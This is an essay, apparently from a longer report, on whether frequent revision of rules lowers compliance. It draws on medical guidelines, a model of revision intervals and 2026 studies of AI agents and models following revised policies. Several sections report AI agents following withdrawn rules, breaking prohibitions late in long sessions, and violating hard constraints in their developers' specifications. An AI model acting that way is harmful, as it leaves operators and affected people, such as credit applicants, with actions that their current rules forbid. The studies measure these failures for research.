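A better survey would ask employees what they think the current rule is and compare their answers with every dated version of the policy. Answers that matched an earlier version would suggest that people had missed a change, while answers that matched no version would suggest that the wording was unclear or that people had never read the policy. Universities and scientific journals would be convenient places to try this because many of them publish their AI policies.

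## When does leaving a rule unrevised do more harm?

A rule that never changes is easy to learn, but if it is wrong, people who follow it can do harm. Until the early 1990s, parents were advised to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The 2005 review *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* found that by 1970 the evidence showed a significantly higher risk of sudden infant death in this position, with odds nearly three times as high as for babies who slept on their backs. Parents who followed the advice over the next twenty years or so put their babies at greater risk.

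The harm from an outdated rule depends on how closely people follow it. A clinician quoted in *Maternal and perinatal guideline development in hospitals in South East Asia* called the situation "very difficult" because everyone at the hospital followed the guidelines, some of which were out of date.

People may also stop following a rule when they notice it is out of date. This is the most direct objection to the idea that frequent revision lowers compliance, because it means too little revision can lower it too.

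### Doctors who blame outdated guidelines

*Clinical practice guideline adherence in oncology* (Bierbaum, Rapport and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 33 cancer doctors at hospitals in Sydney. Twenty-three named slow updating as a barrier to following guidelines. The only more common barrier, named by 25, was that guidelines do not suit complicated patients. Sixteen said regular updating helped. One doctor who had heard new results at a conference expected the guideline to include them six months later, which the doctor called "too late by then".

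Doctors in poorer countries have similar complaints. *Barriers to and facilitators of adherence to evidence-based standard antimicrobial treatment guidelines* (Boltena, Woldie and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 47 doctors in Ethiopian public hospitals. Forty-one said the national treatment guidelines were outdated or lacked clinical detail. The health ministry had introduced the guidelines in 2014 and updated them once, in 2021, two years before the interviews.

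Mung'ong'o, Msilanga and colleagues (2026) checked the records of 397 patients with high blood pressure at five Tanzanian hospitals for *Adherence to National Standard Treatment Guidelines in the management of hypertension*. Staff had followed the national guidelines completely, defined as scoring at least 65% on a checklist, for only 26.2% of the patients. In interviews, staff called the guidelines outdated. One doctor described patients who arrived with an effective drug that the guidelines did not include. A doctor who continues such a treatment lowers measured adherence but may be doing the right thing.

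However, outdated content is unlikely to be the main reason for the low figure. Specialists followed the guidelines completely for 52% of their patients and other medical doctors for 19%, although both groups worked under the same 2021 edition. Staff also described shortages of drugs, equipment and training.

More frequent revision would not have helped everyone in these studies. Ten of the Australian doctors said they were not notified of updates, and 30 of the Ethiopian doctors complained that new versions reached them slowly. The Tanzanian specialist who complained about the wait for new editions wanted one "at least every two to three years". San José revised its AI guidelines after 19 months, which is sooner than the specialist asked for.

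### Guidelines that change all the time

In a living guideline, individual recommendations change as evidence arrives, instead of all together every few years. If frequent revision always put people off, living guidelines should be unpopular.

The Stroke Foundation in Australia was one of the first organisations to produce living guidelines. In *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues asked users to compare the Living Stroke Guidelines with the earlier static versions. Of these users, 69% said they trusted the living version more, 66% said they were more likely to follow it, and 58% said they accessed it more often.

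These figures are the strongest evidence against the claim that revision lowers compliance, but they are self-reports. Users had to compare the new guidelines with their memory of the old ones, and those who liked the guidelines may have been more willing to answer. Saying that they were more likely to follow a guideline is also closer to stating an intention to comply than to reporting behaviour. The number of online visitors to the guidelines rose from 16,517 in 2016 to 53,154 in 2020. These visits are actual use, but someone can open a guideline without following it.

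During the COVID-19 pandemic, an Australian taskforce updated its treatment guidelines every week. Millard, Elliott and colleagues (2021) collected 287 survey responses from health professionals for *Awareness, Value and Use of the Australian living guidelines*. Over 90% called frequent updating very or extremely important, 73% found the guidelines very or extremely trustworthy, and more than half had used them to make clinical decisions. The researchers ran the same survey in two rounds, so some people may have answered twice.

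Surprisingly, these professionals welcomed weekly updates, whereas hospital staff in earlier outbreaks felt overwhelmed by changing instructions. One reason may be that the taskforce gave them a single source to consult instead of many conflicting ones. The website and a weekly message also highlighted changes, so readers could quickly see whether they needed to do anything differently. Doctors could look up a treatment when a patient needed it, but staff have to remember infection-control rules, which apply all day.

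Much of the weekly revision also added new advice instead of changing existing rules. Turner, Elliott and colleagues (2022), in *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19*, count 20 weekly updates in about five months, during which the guidelines grew from 10 recommendations to 66, an average of nearly three more per update. People still need time to learn new advice, but adding it does not make what they already know wrong.

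The stroke guidelines changed even less, although their developers checked the evidence often. Of 44 topics they assessed, 40 had gained new studies since 2017, but the developers had changed the recommendations for only eight and were revising them for six more.

The developers also did not think every topic needed such close attention. A topic is best suited to continual review if it matters for decisions, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new evidence is likely to affect the conclusions. Only nine of the 44 topics clearly met all three criteria. The developers still wanted continual updating in 49 of their 57 assessments, but seldom at short intervals. They recommended monthly searches for evidence in three assessments and yearly searches in 17.

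People may also favour living guidelines partly because they expect a better format. In a German survey, *Guideline for schizophrenia*, about two-thirds of mental health professionals had a positive attitude towards a living guideline that did not exist yet. More than half expected it to be clearer and more practical than the printed version, but fewer than half expected it to be more informative.

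### A revision that brought the rule closer to practice

Revising a rule to be closer to what people already do can raise compliance without anyone changing their behaviour. An Australian trial is an unusually clear example because the guideline changed while the trial was running.

Carey, Sanson-Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Improving adherence to colorectal cancer surveillance guidelines*, studied 604 people who had had surgery for bowel cancer. The guideline at the time recommended a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) at diagnosis or within three to six months of surgery, and then not again for three to five years. Half the participants received a letter explaining these recommendations, and the other half received a general leaflet. About a year later, 31% of the letter group and 27% of the leaflet group had followed the guideline, a difference that was not statistically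 significant.

In December 2011, after the researchers had sent all the letters, a new guideline recommended a colonoscopy one year after surgery, unless the patient had already had a complete one since the operation. The researchers then scored everyone against both versions and found that 29% had followed the old guideline and 49% the new one.

The old recommendations had been in place for more than ten years, so people had plenty of time to learn them. Carey and colleagues think the difference most likely arose because the new guideline was closer to existing practice, and their data support this. Under the old guideline, 65% of patients had too many colonoscopies. The most common pattern was one at diagnosis and another 12 to 14 months later, which complied with the new guideline.

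The 20-point difference does not measure a change in behaviour, because both figures describe the same patients, many of whom had completed the study before the new guideline came out. It is better to compare people who answered the final survey before the change with those who answered after it. In the first group, 65% had had a colonoscopy during the follow-up period, compared with 76% in the second. Some doctors may have responded to the revision, but the researchers did not plan this comparison, and patients had to remember when their examinations took place.

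The new guideline also changed what counted as non-compliance. Most patients who did not comply with the old guideline had been examined too often, but under the new one, 46% of all patients had been examined too seldom and only 5% too often.

An employer could raise compliance with its AI policy by permitting whatever staff already do. When San José allowed coding with AI, which it had previously banned, any programmers who had been ignoring the ban became compliant. Whether such a revision improves the policy depends on why the original rule existed. If staff upload customer data to public chatbots, allowing it would raise compliance without making the data any safer.

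### How quickly do rules go out of date?

Guideline developers have measured how long their advice lasts. The table combines an estimate by Shekelle and colleagues, described in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, with figures from *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* by McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024). The 2024 figures are for NICE, which publishes national clinical guidelines in England.

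| Guidance | Time until half was out of date, updated or withdrawn |
|---|---|
| 17 guidelines from a US government agency | 5.8 years |
| NICE clinical guidelines | 5 years |
| NICE living recommendations on COVID-19, all | 739 days |
| of which on organising services | 739 days |
| of which on diagnosis | 368 days |
| of which on drugs | 335 days |

Publishers do not always keep up even with slow change. *Updated recommendations* examined nine NICE guidelines published between 2007 and 2013 that updated earlier ones, and found a median of 7.2 years between versions. If a typical guideline stays current for five years, clinicians would have used an outdated one for about two years.

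Even for a single disease, some medical advice lasted more than twice as long as other advice. AI usage rules probably also differ in how long they last. A list of approved chatbots can be wrong as soon as a supplier releases a new model, but a rule against revealing customers' medical records should last much longer. Revising the whole policy as often as its shortest-lived rule needs would make people check many rules that had no reason to change.

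### A simple model of the best interval

A simple model can illustrate the trade-off between giving people time to learn a rule and keeping it correct. Suppose an employer replaces a rule every T days with a version that is correct that day. Nobody knows the new version at first, and people take an average of d days to learn it. Each version has a constant daily chance r of becoming wrong, for example because the technology changes.

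After t days, a share 1 − exp(−t/d) of people have learned the current version, and the chance that it is still correct is exp(−rt). Multiplying the two gives the expected share of people following a correct rule on that day. The average over the whole period between revisions is:

(1/T) × ∫ from 0 to T of (1 − exp(−t/d)) × exp(−rt) dt

The table uses made-up values of 30 days for the learning delay and 1/365 per day for the rate, so a version lasts a year on average before it becomes wrong.

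| Days between revisions | Average share who know the current version | Average chance that it is still correct | Average share following a correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 96% | 35% |
| 90 | 68% | 89% | 59% |
| 180 | 83% | 79% | 64% |
| 365 | 92% | 63% | 56% |

With monthly revisions, the rule is nearly always correct, but most people have not learned it before the next version arrives. Nearly everyone knows a rule that is revised yearly, but it is wrong more than a third of the time. The best interval is about 163 days, and any interval from four to seven months comes within two percentage points of the best result.

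Revising too often can be worse than waiting a long time. Revising every two years gives 39%, slightly better than monthly revisions. At three years, the figure falls to 29%, and monthly revisions would be better.

In this model, compliance is the share of people who know the current version of the rule, whether or not that version is correct. That share always rises as revisions become rarer. Frequent revision can still be worthwhile even though it lowers compliance, because following a wrong rule does little good.

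Frequent revision works better when people learn new rules quickly. If they took a week on average to learn a new version, the best interval between revisions would be about 76 days, and 81% would follow a correct rule. If they took 90 days, the best interval would be about 278 days, and 45% would follow a correct rule. The best interval is roughly the square root of 2d/r, so it is about half as long for employees who learn four times as fast.

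Speeding up learning is difficult. Leong, Kallis and colleagues (2025), in *How are generalist doctors made aware, on an ongoing basis*, found no clear evidence to support any strategy for telling doctors about all the new and updated guidelines that concern them. In one study they reviewed, trainee doctors who received printed guidelines felt more familiar with the content but did no better when tested on it. An employer that asked staff whether they knew the new AI policy could therefore underestimate how long they take to learn it.

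The COVID-19 recommendations can be used to roughly check the other made-up number. NICE updated or withdrew them about once per 650 days of use. At that rate, with a 30-day learning delay, the best interval would be about seven months. Recommendations may have become wrong less often than NICE changed them, because some updates only corrected links or wording.

But these recommendations did not expire at the steady rate used in the model. About a quarter lasted between 739 and 781 days, a range of only six weeks, probably because NICE withdrew or merged many at the same time. AI usage rules might also go out of date in batches, for instance when a new kind of AI product appears.

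The model omits several other things that could change the best interval:

- People start from zero after every revision, even if the new version differs by one word. In practice, someone who follows the old version will often comply with most of the new one.
- Everyone who knows a rule follows it. If people ignore rules that they can see are outdated, long intervals would also reduce compliance.
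- The learning delay stays the same. Fatigue or habituation could lengthen it when revisions are frequent, and practice could shorten it.
- All mistakes are equally serious. A wrong rule on how to label AI-made images does less harm than a wrong rule on how babies should sleep.

The employer in the model also revises on fixed dates, whether or not the rule needs it. Suppose it instead waits until the rule becomes wrong, notices at once, and publishes a correct version 29 days later, about the average time NICE took after deciding on an update. With the original values of d and r, an average of about 86% of people would follow a correct rule, compared with 64% under the best fixed schedule. The employer would also make fewer than half as many revisions, an average of 394 days apart.

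Noticing at once that a rule needs revising takes a lot of work. NICE searched for new evidence on COVID-19 every week. The Australian taskforce had the equivalent of 11 full-time staff and more than 200 other contributors, and it had screened over 4,000 publications by August 2020. According to Turner and colleagues, some staff were still working until midnight five months after the project began. Few employers could put that much effort into an AI policy, but most have far fewer rules to check and no medical literature to search.

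## Do AI agents follow a rule after its text has been changed?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that AI agents usually change their behaviour to follow a revised rule when the new version is the only one they see. They do worse when old versions remain in the files they search, or when the rule appeared much earlier in a long conversation. Employees may need weeks to learn a new version, but an agent can read it at the start of its next task. If the operator replaces the old text everywhere, agents therefore have almost none of the learning delay that makes frequent revision difficult for people.

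### When the model sees only the current version

Developers often keep instructions for coding agents in files called Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic introduced. A Skill might tell the agent which test to run before it finishes, or which folder to use for notes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, traced the history of 7,959 of these files in public code repositories. At least 40% had been changed. Among those, the median time between versions was under three days, whereas AI policies for people usually go months or years without revision.

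Of the 2,608 files whose first and last versions differed, 55% had gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. About 38% of the revisions carried the signature of an AI agent or bot, so AI systems already help write the rules they work under.

To measure the effect of a revision, Wang and colleagues looked for added rules that named something specific, such as a command or a file. For each rule, a language model wrote a request that called for the rule without mentioning it. The tested models answered the request several times with each version of the Skill, old and new, in their context. A program checked whether each answer contained the command or file name that the rule required.

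For example, the maintainer of a note-taking Skill added an instruction to read an index of projects. The researchers asked each of 16 models for help filing a note about marketing, five times with the old version of the Skill and five times with the new one. None of the 80 answers with the old version mentioned the index, but 43 of the 80 with the new version did.

Across 300 added rules, the 16 models complied in about 25% of answers when given the old version and 66% when given the new one. All 16 are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Five closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI improved by about as much on a smaller set of rules. Compliance under the old version was above zero mainly because about a third of the old versions already mentioned the command or file.

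An answer could pass this check just by repeating a name the model had seen in the file. The researchers therefore also tested a sentence that named the command or file without telling the model to use it. The actual rule raised compliance by 15 percentage points more than this sentence did, so the instruction itself had an effect.

Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points on each of eight models, which is the desired result if the maintainer wanted the agent to stop following the rule. The drop was largest, at 58 points, for 24 rules that maintainers had replaced with something else. It was 12 points for 27 rules that they had deleted as duplicates, which presumably still applied. These two samples are small, but they suggest that deleting duplicates could reduce compliance with a rule that the maintainer meant to keep.

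People often keep following an old rule out of habit, as many did with password changes. The models in this experiment had no such habit, because they saw one version at a time and had no memory of the other. The results therefore show how well models follow a new rule when no older rule conflicts with it. They don't show what happens when the old rule is still in the context or was learned in training.

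A long rulebook also overloads an employee much earlier than a model, because the employee runs out of time and patience while the model reads the whole file every time. Wang and colleagues tested rules whose wording stayed the same while the rest of the file grew, and found no detectable effect on compliance with them. The benefit of a newly added rule did shrink, from 42 points to 27, when the Skill filled three-quarters of the text the model could take in. The researchers capped that text at 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), far less than many current models accept.

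The experiment covered only some kinds of rules. The researchers kept 17% of the candidate rules, because a program can check for a named command but not for good judgement. Prohibitions made up 22% of the kept rules and 32% of the rejected ones, while conditional rules made up 25% of the kept rules and 32% of the rejected ones. Many AI usage rules are prohibitions, such as San José's rule against putting confidential material into outside tools. The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning, and using it might have changed how well they followed the rules.

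### Does the agent open the file?

In these tests, the researchers put the Skill directly into the prompt. Real coding tools usually show the agent only a Skill's name and description, and the agent decides whether to open the rest.

Wang and colleagues gave four agents 80 tasks in an isolated test environment. When the whole Skill was in the prompt, the new version raised the share of runs in which the agent took the required action by 23 points. When the agents had to open the Skill file themselves, the gain was 12 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 19 points either way, but the three open-weight agents gained only about 38% as much when they had to open the file as when the Skill was in the prompt.

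The researchers reported where the rule got lost for two of the agents. The last row of the table is the product of the other three rows and is only approximate.

| Step | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the Skill | 88% | 89% |
| Saw the new rule, after opening the Skill | 69% | 71% |
| Took the required action, after seeing the rule | 88% | 61% |
| Completed all three steps | 53% | 39% |

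These losses resemble those that occur between writing a clinical guideline and treating a patient. The test itself caused part of the loss at the second step, because the software displayed only the first and last 2,000 characters of a file. An agent that opened a long Skill therefore could not see a rule in the middle of it.

An agent that doesn't open the file is like an employee who doesn't open a policy e-mail, but habituation cannot explain the agent's behavior. These agents remembered no earlier revisions, so they would have been as likely to pay attention to a tenth revision as to the first.

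### Old versions in the documents

Operators often fail to replace the old text everywhere, because other files repeat it or depend on it. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, warns that every updated policy silently makes statements in other files wrong. These mismatches were the largest category in the study's records, at 41%, and a single check by a language model missed half of them.

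*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a company's policies keep changing. A "builder" model reads a fictional company's documents and staff chats and writes a customer-support agent. The company then changes its policies five times, and after each change the builder has to update the agent without a list of what changed. Simulated customers bring problems to the agent, and a program checks whether the agent takes the actions that the current policy requires, such as paying the right refund.

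The experiment produced 15,571 conversations. Every support agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences between agents came from how the builders had prepared them.

The hardest test involved a fictional airline with more than 10,000 documents, including old drafts and superseded policies. Six builders each made agents of six designs. In two designs, the agent searched the raw documents. In the other four, the builder compiled the policies into notes, prompts or a graph of linked facts, and rewrote them at each stage. The table shows the percentage of customer problems the agents handled correctly.

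| Design | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled graph | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Compiled notes, read with file commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Compiled prompts | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Compiled notes, search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Raw documents, read with file commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Raw documents, search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

The pass rate was 11 to 13 points lower for changed rules than for new ones with raw documents, and 3 to 7 points lower with compiled ones. Devanathan and colleagues explain that raw documents keep the old policy next to the current one, whereas a builder that rewrites its notes overwrites the old rule.

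Unchanged rules are arguably a better baseline, because they show how an agent handles an existing, unrevised rule. Against that baseline, both raw designs lost 7 points on changed rules, while the compiled designs ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 2. With either baseline, raw documents lost about six or seven points more than compiled ones on average. The problems differed across the three columns, and some may have been harder, but all six designs faced the same problems, so difficulty does not easily explain that difference.

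The number of old versions also seemed to matter. Airline agents that had every rule they needed handled about seven in ten problems correctly before old versions accumulated, and about one in three once they had six or more.

This is a correlation, so the old versions may not have caused the failures. A rule that has changed many times may be harder to apply, and a builder that leaves old versions in place may make other mistakes. A few old versions could be harmless. On one problem about a hotel refund, agents that held three or four of them succeeded in all 14 attempts. Devanathan and colleagues ran each combination of builder and design only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. A better test would add old versions to a working agent and give it the same problems again.

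A support agent that starts every conversation afresh has to work out each time which version of a rule is current from whatever dates and labels the documents have, whereas a nurse who finds two versions of a ward guideline can ask and remember the answer. Clear labels seem to help, since adding contradictory pages marked as drafts or archived did not reduce accuracy in a separate test with a small collection of documents.

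Agents had more trouble when a rule was removed without a replacement. The researchers deleted the sentence that said which team handled requests to export audit logs. The agent should then have left the team blank or passed the customer to a person. But agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these problems by sending the requests to a team named only in a note marked as no longer in effect.

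Some of the freelancers interviewed about AI policies similarly applied a previous client's rules to a new client. Those rules had once applied to the freelancers, whereas the agents used a note that the company had explicitly withdrawn. An employer that deletes a rule may therefore need to tell its agents what to do without it.

Outdated rules were only one cause of failure. Even when the airline agents had every rule they needed, they failed about four in ten problems overall, sometimes because they did not ask the customer for an important detail. The doctors surveyed in Khartoum showed a similar gap.

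### A new version waiting for approval

An agent can also follow an old rule because it has not yet received the new one. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that checked the identities of people applying for consumer credit. The company's compliance team changed the policy to remove an extra check for applicants above a certain credit score. An automated feed delivered the new version, but a person had to approve it before the agent could retrieve it. Until then, the agent kept putting these applicants through the extra check.

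The company's internal auditors found the problem, which its monitoring of the agent had missed. The mistake caused applicants unnecessary trouble and, according to Guda and colleagues, raised a possible concern under US consumer-protection law. If the revision had made the checks stricter, the same delay would have let through applicants who needed a closer look.

Whether the agent broke a rule depends on when the new version took effect. The auditors treated the compliance team's decision as binding, so the agent was out of compliance even though it followed the latest policy it could retrieve. The same behaviour would have been compliant if the company had dated the new policy from its approval.

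Ambulance staff in Norway were in a similar position when they had to wait for their regional health trust to approve new resuscitation guidelines. More training would not have helped them or the agent. But the staff could hear about the new guidelines from colleagues and ask why their service was not using them yet. The agent could learn of the change only from its document store, so it had no reason to question the extra check.

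This case comes from one company, so it shows how such a failure can happen but not how common it is. Guda and colleagues do not report how long the delay lasted or how many applicants it affected. They also blame the approval step for the delay in one place but describe that step as a response to the failure in another.

### Rules that change or fade during a conversation

Sometimes a user changes a rule partway through a conversation, so the old and new versions are both in the context. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested this with seven models and five scenarios. In one scenario, the user asked the model to finish every answer with the word "END", then later changed the word to "DONE". The models followed the old rule in one of 35 cases.

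The researchers then repeated the test with a list of active rules that the software inserted as a reminder. When the list still contained the old rule, the models followed it in 26 of 35 cases (74%), even though the user had changed it in the conversation. When the list contained the new rule, they never followed the old one.

An out-of-date reminder can therefore do more harm than no reminder. Last year's rules on an office wall could have the same effect, but an employee who had just heard about the change would probably notice the contradiction and ask about it. The exact percentages come from only five scenarios and may not apply elsewhere, but the difference between the two lists is too large to be due to chance.

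Models can also stop following a rule that nobody has changed. Zhu and Yuan stated a rule at the start of a conversation, continued with related questions, and then checked whether the model answered correctly and still followed the rule. They tested three models in conversations of up to 50 turns. Between turn 12 and turn 50, the success rate fell from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, from 96% to 83% for GPT-5.4, and from 54% to 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

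In the main test, which stopped at 12 turns, the models could still state the rule in 70 of the 79 cases where they broke it. This looks like the gap in people between knowing a rule and following it. But 47 of the 79 failures came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in a smaller follow-up test that model could not state the rule in any of ten cases. How often models can state a rule they have broken may therefore depend on how researchers ask.

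The decline occurs partly because the rule becomes a smaller part of a growing context. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes robot-control sessions with hundreds of steps, each of which adds text or images after a safety rule stated near the beginning. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect for revised Skills. In single answers from four small open-weight models, about three-fifths of the benefit of a new rule remained in a context of 15,000 tokens, and about two-fifths in one of 40,000.

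Agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested three formatting rules that required something and five that forbade something, during long software-debugging sessions. Models kept following the requirements but increasingly broke the prohibitions. One exception was Gemma 4 31B, which broke almost none in 363 trials. An operator that checked only the requirements would miss these violations.

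A rule can also disappear from the context. When a session gets too long, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary, which may leave the rule out. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested this with nine tasks and seven models. The loss mainly affected rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or a restriction on external e-mail. It had little effect on rules against actions the models would have refused anyway, such as leaking passwords.

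An employer's latest rule change is often specific to that employer, so if the summary of an agent's earlier context omits the change, the agent has no other source for it. The agent may also have no sign that there is anything to look up. A tired employee may neglect the rule too, but will often remember that it exists and can look it up. However, an agent can start a new session with the full rule in its context, while an employee's security fatigue may last for months.

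### Verdicts that do not depend on the rule

Some companies give a language model a rule and a description of a case, and ask it to judge whether a person or another system is complying. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's verdict depends on the rule at all. They gave five models about 3,900 cases from 20 areas, including the EU's AI Act and OpenAI's policies. They deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or reversed it by changing "must" to "must not".

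The verdict changed in only 5% of cases when the researchers deleted the rule, 8% when they replaced it and 7% when they reversed it. But the four general-purpose models were right in 90% to 92% of cases with the original rule, and their accuracy without any rule was within four percentage points of that. The fifth model, a safety filter the researchers had adapted for a task it was not trained to do, was right only about half the time.

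The general-purpose models must have reached many correct verdicts from the description of the case, perhaps helped by their training. This works as long as the rule is what one would expect. Suppose a model checks whether San José's programmers comply with the city's AI guidelines, and treats any use of AI to write code as a violation because it sounds risky. That verdict would have been right before April 2025, while the city still banned this, but wrong afterwards. Giving the model the new guidelines would not help if its verdict never depended on them.

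Ordinary accuracy tests could fail to show that a model is ignoring a rule's revision, because most cases have the same answer under the old and new versions.

The low figures do not prove that the models ignored the rules. If a description makes the answer obvious, a model can read the rule carefully and still give the same verdict it would have given without it. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked at cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 of these. When they replaced the rule in these cases, the verdict changed 73% to 78% of the time. They conclude that models respond to the rule when it decides the outcome.

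This control is weaker than it looks because the researchers selected cases in which removing the rule changed the verdict, and replacing a rule also removes it. Randomly reshuffling the verdicts would have produced changes in 67% to 72% of cases, depending on the model, and only one of the four models clearly exceeded its own chance rate.

Reversing the rule is more like a real revision, because the new text covers the same subject but requires the opposite. In the same kind of case, reversing the rule changed the verdict only 33% to 52% of the time. Those figures come from 31 to 53 cases per model, and changing "must" to "must not" does not always reverse the correct answer. Even so, they give little reason to assume that a model will notice when an employer reverses a rule.

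Other features of the experiment could have made the models look less sensitive than they are. The prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so the important part was sometimes missing. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Sensitivity also depended on the task. When the largest model had to decide whether a contract supported a given statement, altering the statement changed its verdict in 32% of cases.

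Sadhu and colleagues asked models to copy out the relevant clause before giving a verdict, which might keep them from overlooking a change in the rules. On cases where the verdict had never changed, this did not significantly improve any model's accuracy, and it lowered one model's by about three points. The general-purpose models were already right in most of these cases, which left little room for improvement, so the test cannot show whether quoting the clause would help a model notice a revision.

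## What happens when a model was trained on an earlier version of its rules?

A model keeps the behaviour it learned in training until its developer trains it again or someone supplies the new rule in a prompt. An older model may therefore break a rule that did not exist when its training ended. Older models break more of their developers' current rules than newer ones do, but their training was also weaker in other ways, and the available tests cannot measure how much of the difference comes from outdated rules.

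### How a document becomes behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company's models should behave. Developers can train a model on such a document in several ways. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, compared some of them on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B, using a document they adapted partly from Claude's constitution.

In one method, Constitutional AI, the model answers a request, criticises its answer by comparing it with the document, and rewrites the answer. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In another, deliberative alignment, the model writes its reasoning and answer with the document in its context, and the researchers train it to produce the same text without the document. In a third, the researchers reward the model during training when a judge, which can be a copy of the same model,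 finds that its answers comply with the document.

All of these methods store the rules in the model's parameters (weights), so the model can follow them without a copy of the document. When the rules are revised, the developer therefore has to produce new answers or rewards from the new text, then train and release another model.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training may lag behind updates to the Spec. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so it expects its models to fall short of some rules when it publishes them.

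OpenAI also gives reasons for non-compliance that are unrelated to revision. Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. A model that breaks a current rule has therefore not necessarily learned an older version of it.

### How the Model Spec has changed

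OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's release notes list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026.

| Date | Main changes | Days since the previous revision listed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | New order of authority; principles for agents that take actions | – |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; new section on supporting users' ties to other people | 45 |
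| 18 December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 | 52 |
| 18 August 2026 | Guidance on relationships with teenage users; outdated guidance removed | 243 |

Until the September revision, rules at the top level, called "Platform", had the same authority as those at the "System" level. OpenAI then renamed the top level "Root" and placed it above System, so nothing in a conversation can override a Root rule. A model trained on the earlier version would have learned no ranking between the two levels.

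Most of the other changes added or clarified guidance. A model trained before December 2025 had no special principles for teenagers, but it had not learned the opposite of the new ones. As with Australia's weekly COVID-19 guidelines, many revisions left existing knowledge correct but incomplete.

Removing outdated guidance can cause a different problem, because advice that the newest model doesn't need may still be useful for an older one. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering problems that required calculation. According to OpenAI, newer models learn to do this without the advice. But older models can stay in service for a long time. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but developers could still use it in their own products at the time.

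### Testing old and new models against one document

*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, November 2026) tested models against their own developer's document and a competitor's. Rhodes and Singer used language models to extract 1,003 rules from eleven documents, including the Model Spec of December 2025 and Claude's constitution. They kept rules that a model could follow or break in a single response, and wrote four requests for each of 397 rules, ranging from a direct question to one that pressed the model to break the rule. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the answers.

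The table shows the results for hard constraints, which Rhodes and Singer define as rules worded with "must", "shall" or "may not".

| Model | Its developer's document | Answers that broke a hard constraint | Hard constraints broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude's constitution | 0 of 88 (0%) | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude's constitution | 3 of 87 (3%) | 9% |
| GPT-4o | Model Spec | 58 of 160 (36%) | 71% |

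Part of this gap comes from the documents. The two Claude models broke the Model Spec's hard constraints in about 19% of their answers, so the Model Spec seems harder to follow than the constitution. But GPT-4o broke them almost twice as often.

The absolute violation rates are probably too high. The extracted rules often lost their exceptions, so a model that correctly applied an exception could count as breaking the rule. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, and models usually follow such rules reliably. The rates also depended on the judge. On a sample of 40 answers, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35% with the main judge, 22.5% with a Google model and 42.5% with an OpenAI model. But the Claude models did much better than GPT-4o with all three judges.

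The version of GPT-4o in the study was sixteen months older than the Model Spec it was tested against. To check whether the model's age explained the result, the study also tested GPT-5.5, released four months after that Model Spec. On the mildest and the most insistent requests, GPT-4o broke hard constraints in 41.5% of answers and GPT-5.5 in 31.7%, compared with 22% and 23% for the Claude models. The margins of error for the two OpenAI models overlap, but GPT-5.5 was clearly better across all the rules together.

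Rhodes and Singer conclude that age does not explain the result, because the newer OpenAI model still broke more rules than the Claude models. This shows that age is not the whole explanation, but not how much of GPT-4o's higher rate comes from outdated rules, because the two OpenAI models differ in their overall training and the study used only one version of the Model Spec.

Anthropic released both Claude models before December 2025 and had its own document to train them on, yet they broke the Model Spec's hard constraints about half as often as GPT-4o. A model can evidently follow much of the December version without being trained on it, so GPT-4o's high rate probably has more to do with weaker training in general than with outdated rules. Researchers could test this by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.5 separately on the rules OpenAI had changed since 2024 and the rules it had not. If outdated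 rules were the problem, GPT-4o would trail by more on the changed ones.

OpenAI's own tests have the same limitation. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave 596 prompts to several generations of models. Compliance rates were 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They expected some increase simply because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. OpenAI calls this effect small but gives no figure for it.

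The last two scores support OpenAI's view. GPT-5 came out before the September 2025 revision and GPT-5.4 after the December one, so outdated rules should have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, yet it scored two points higher. However, GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers and may have favoured its own, and the prompts did not cover agents, which were a main subject of the September revision.

### Rules in the weights or in the prompt

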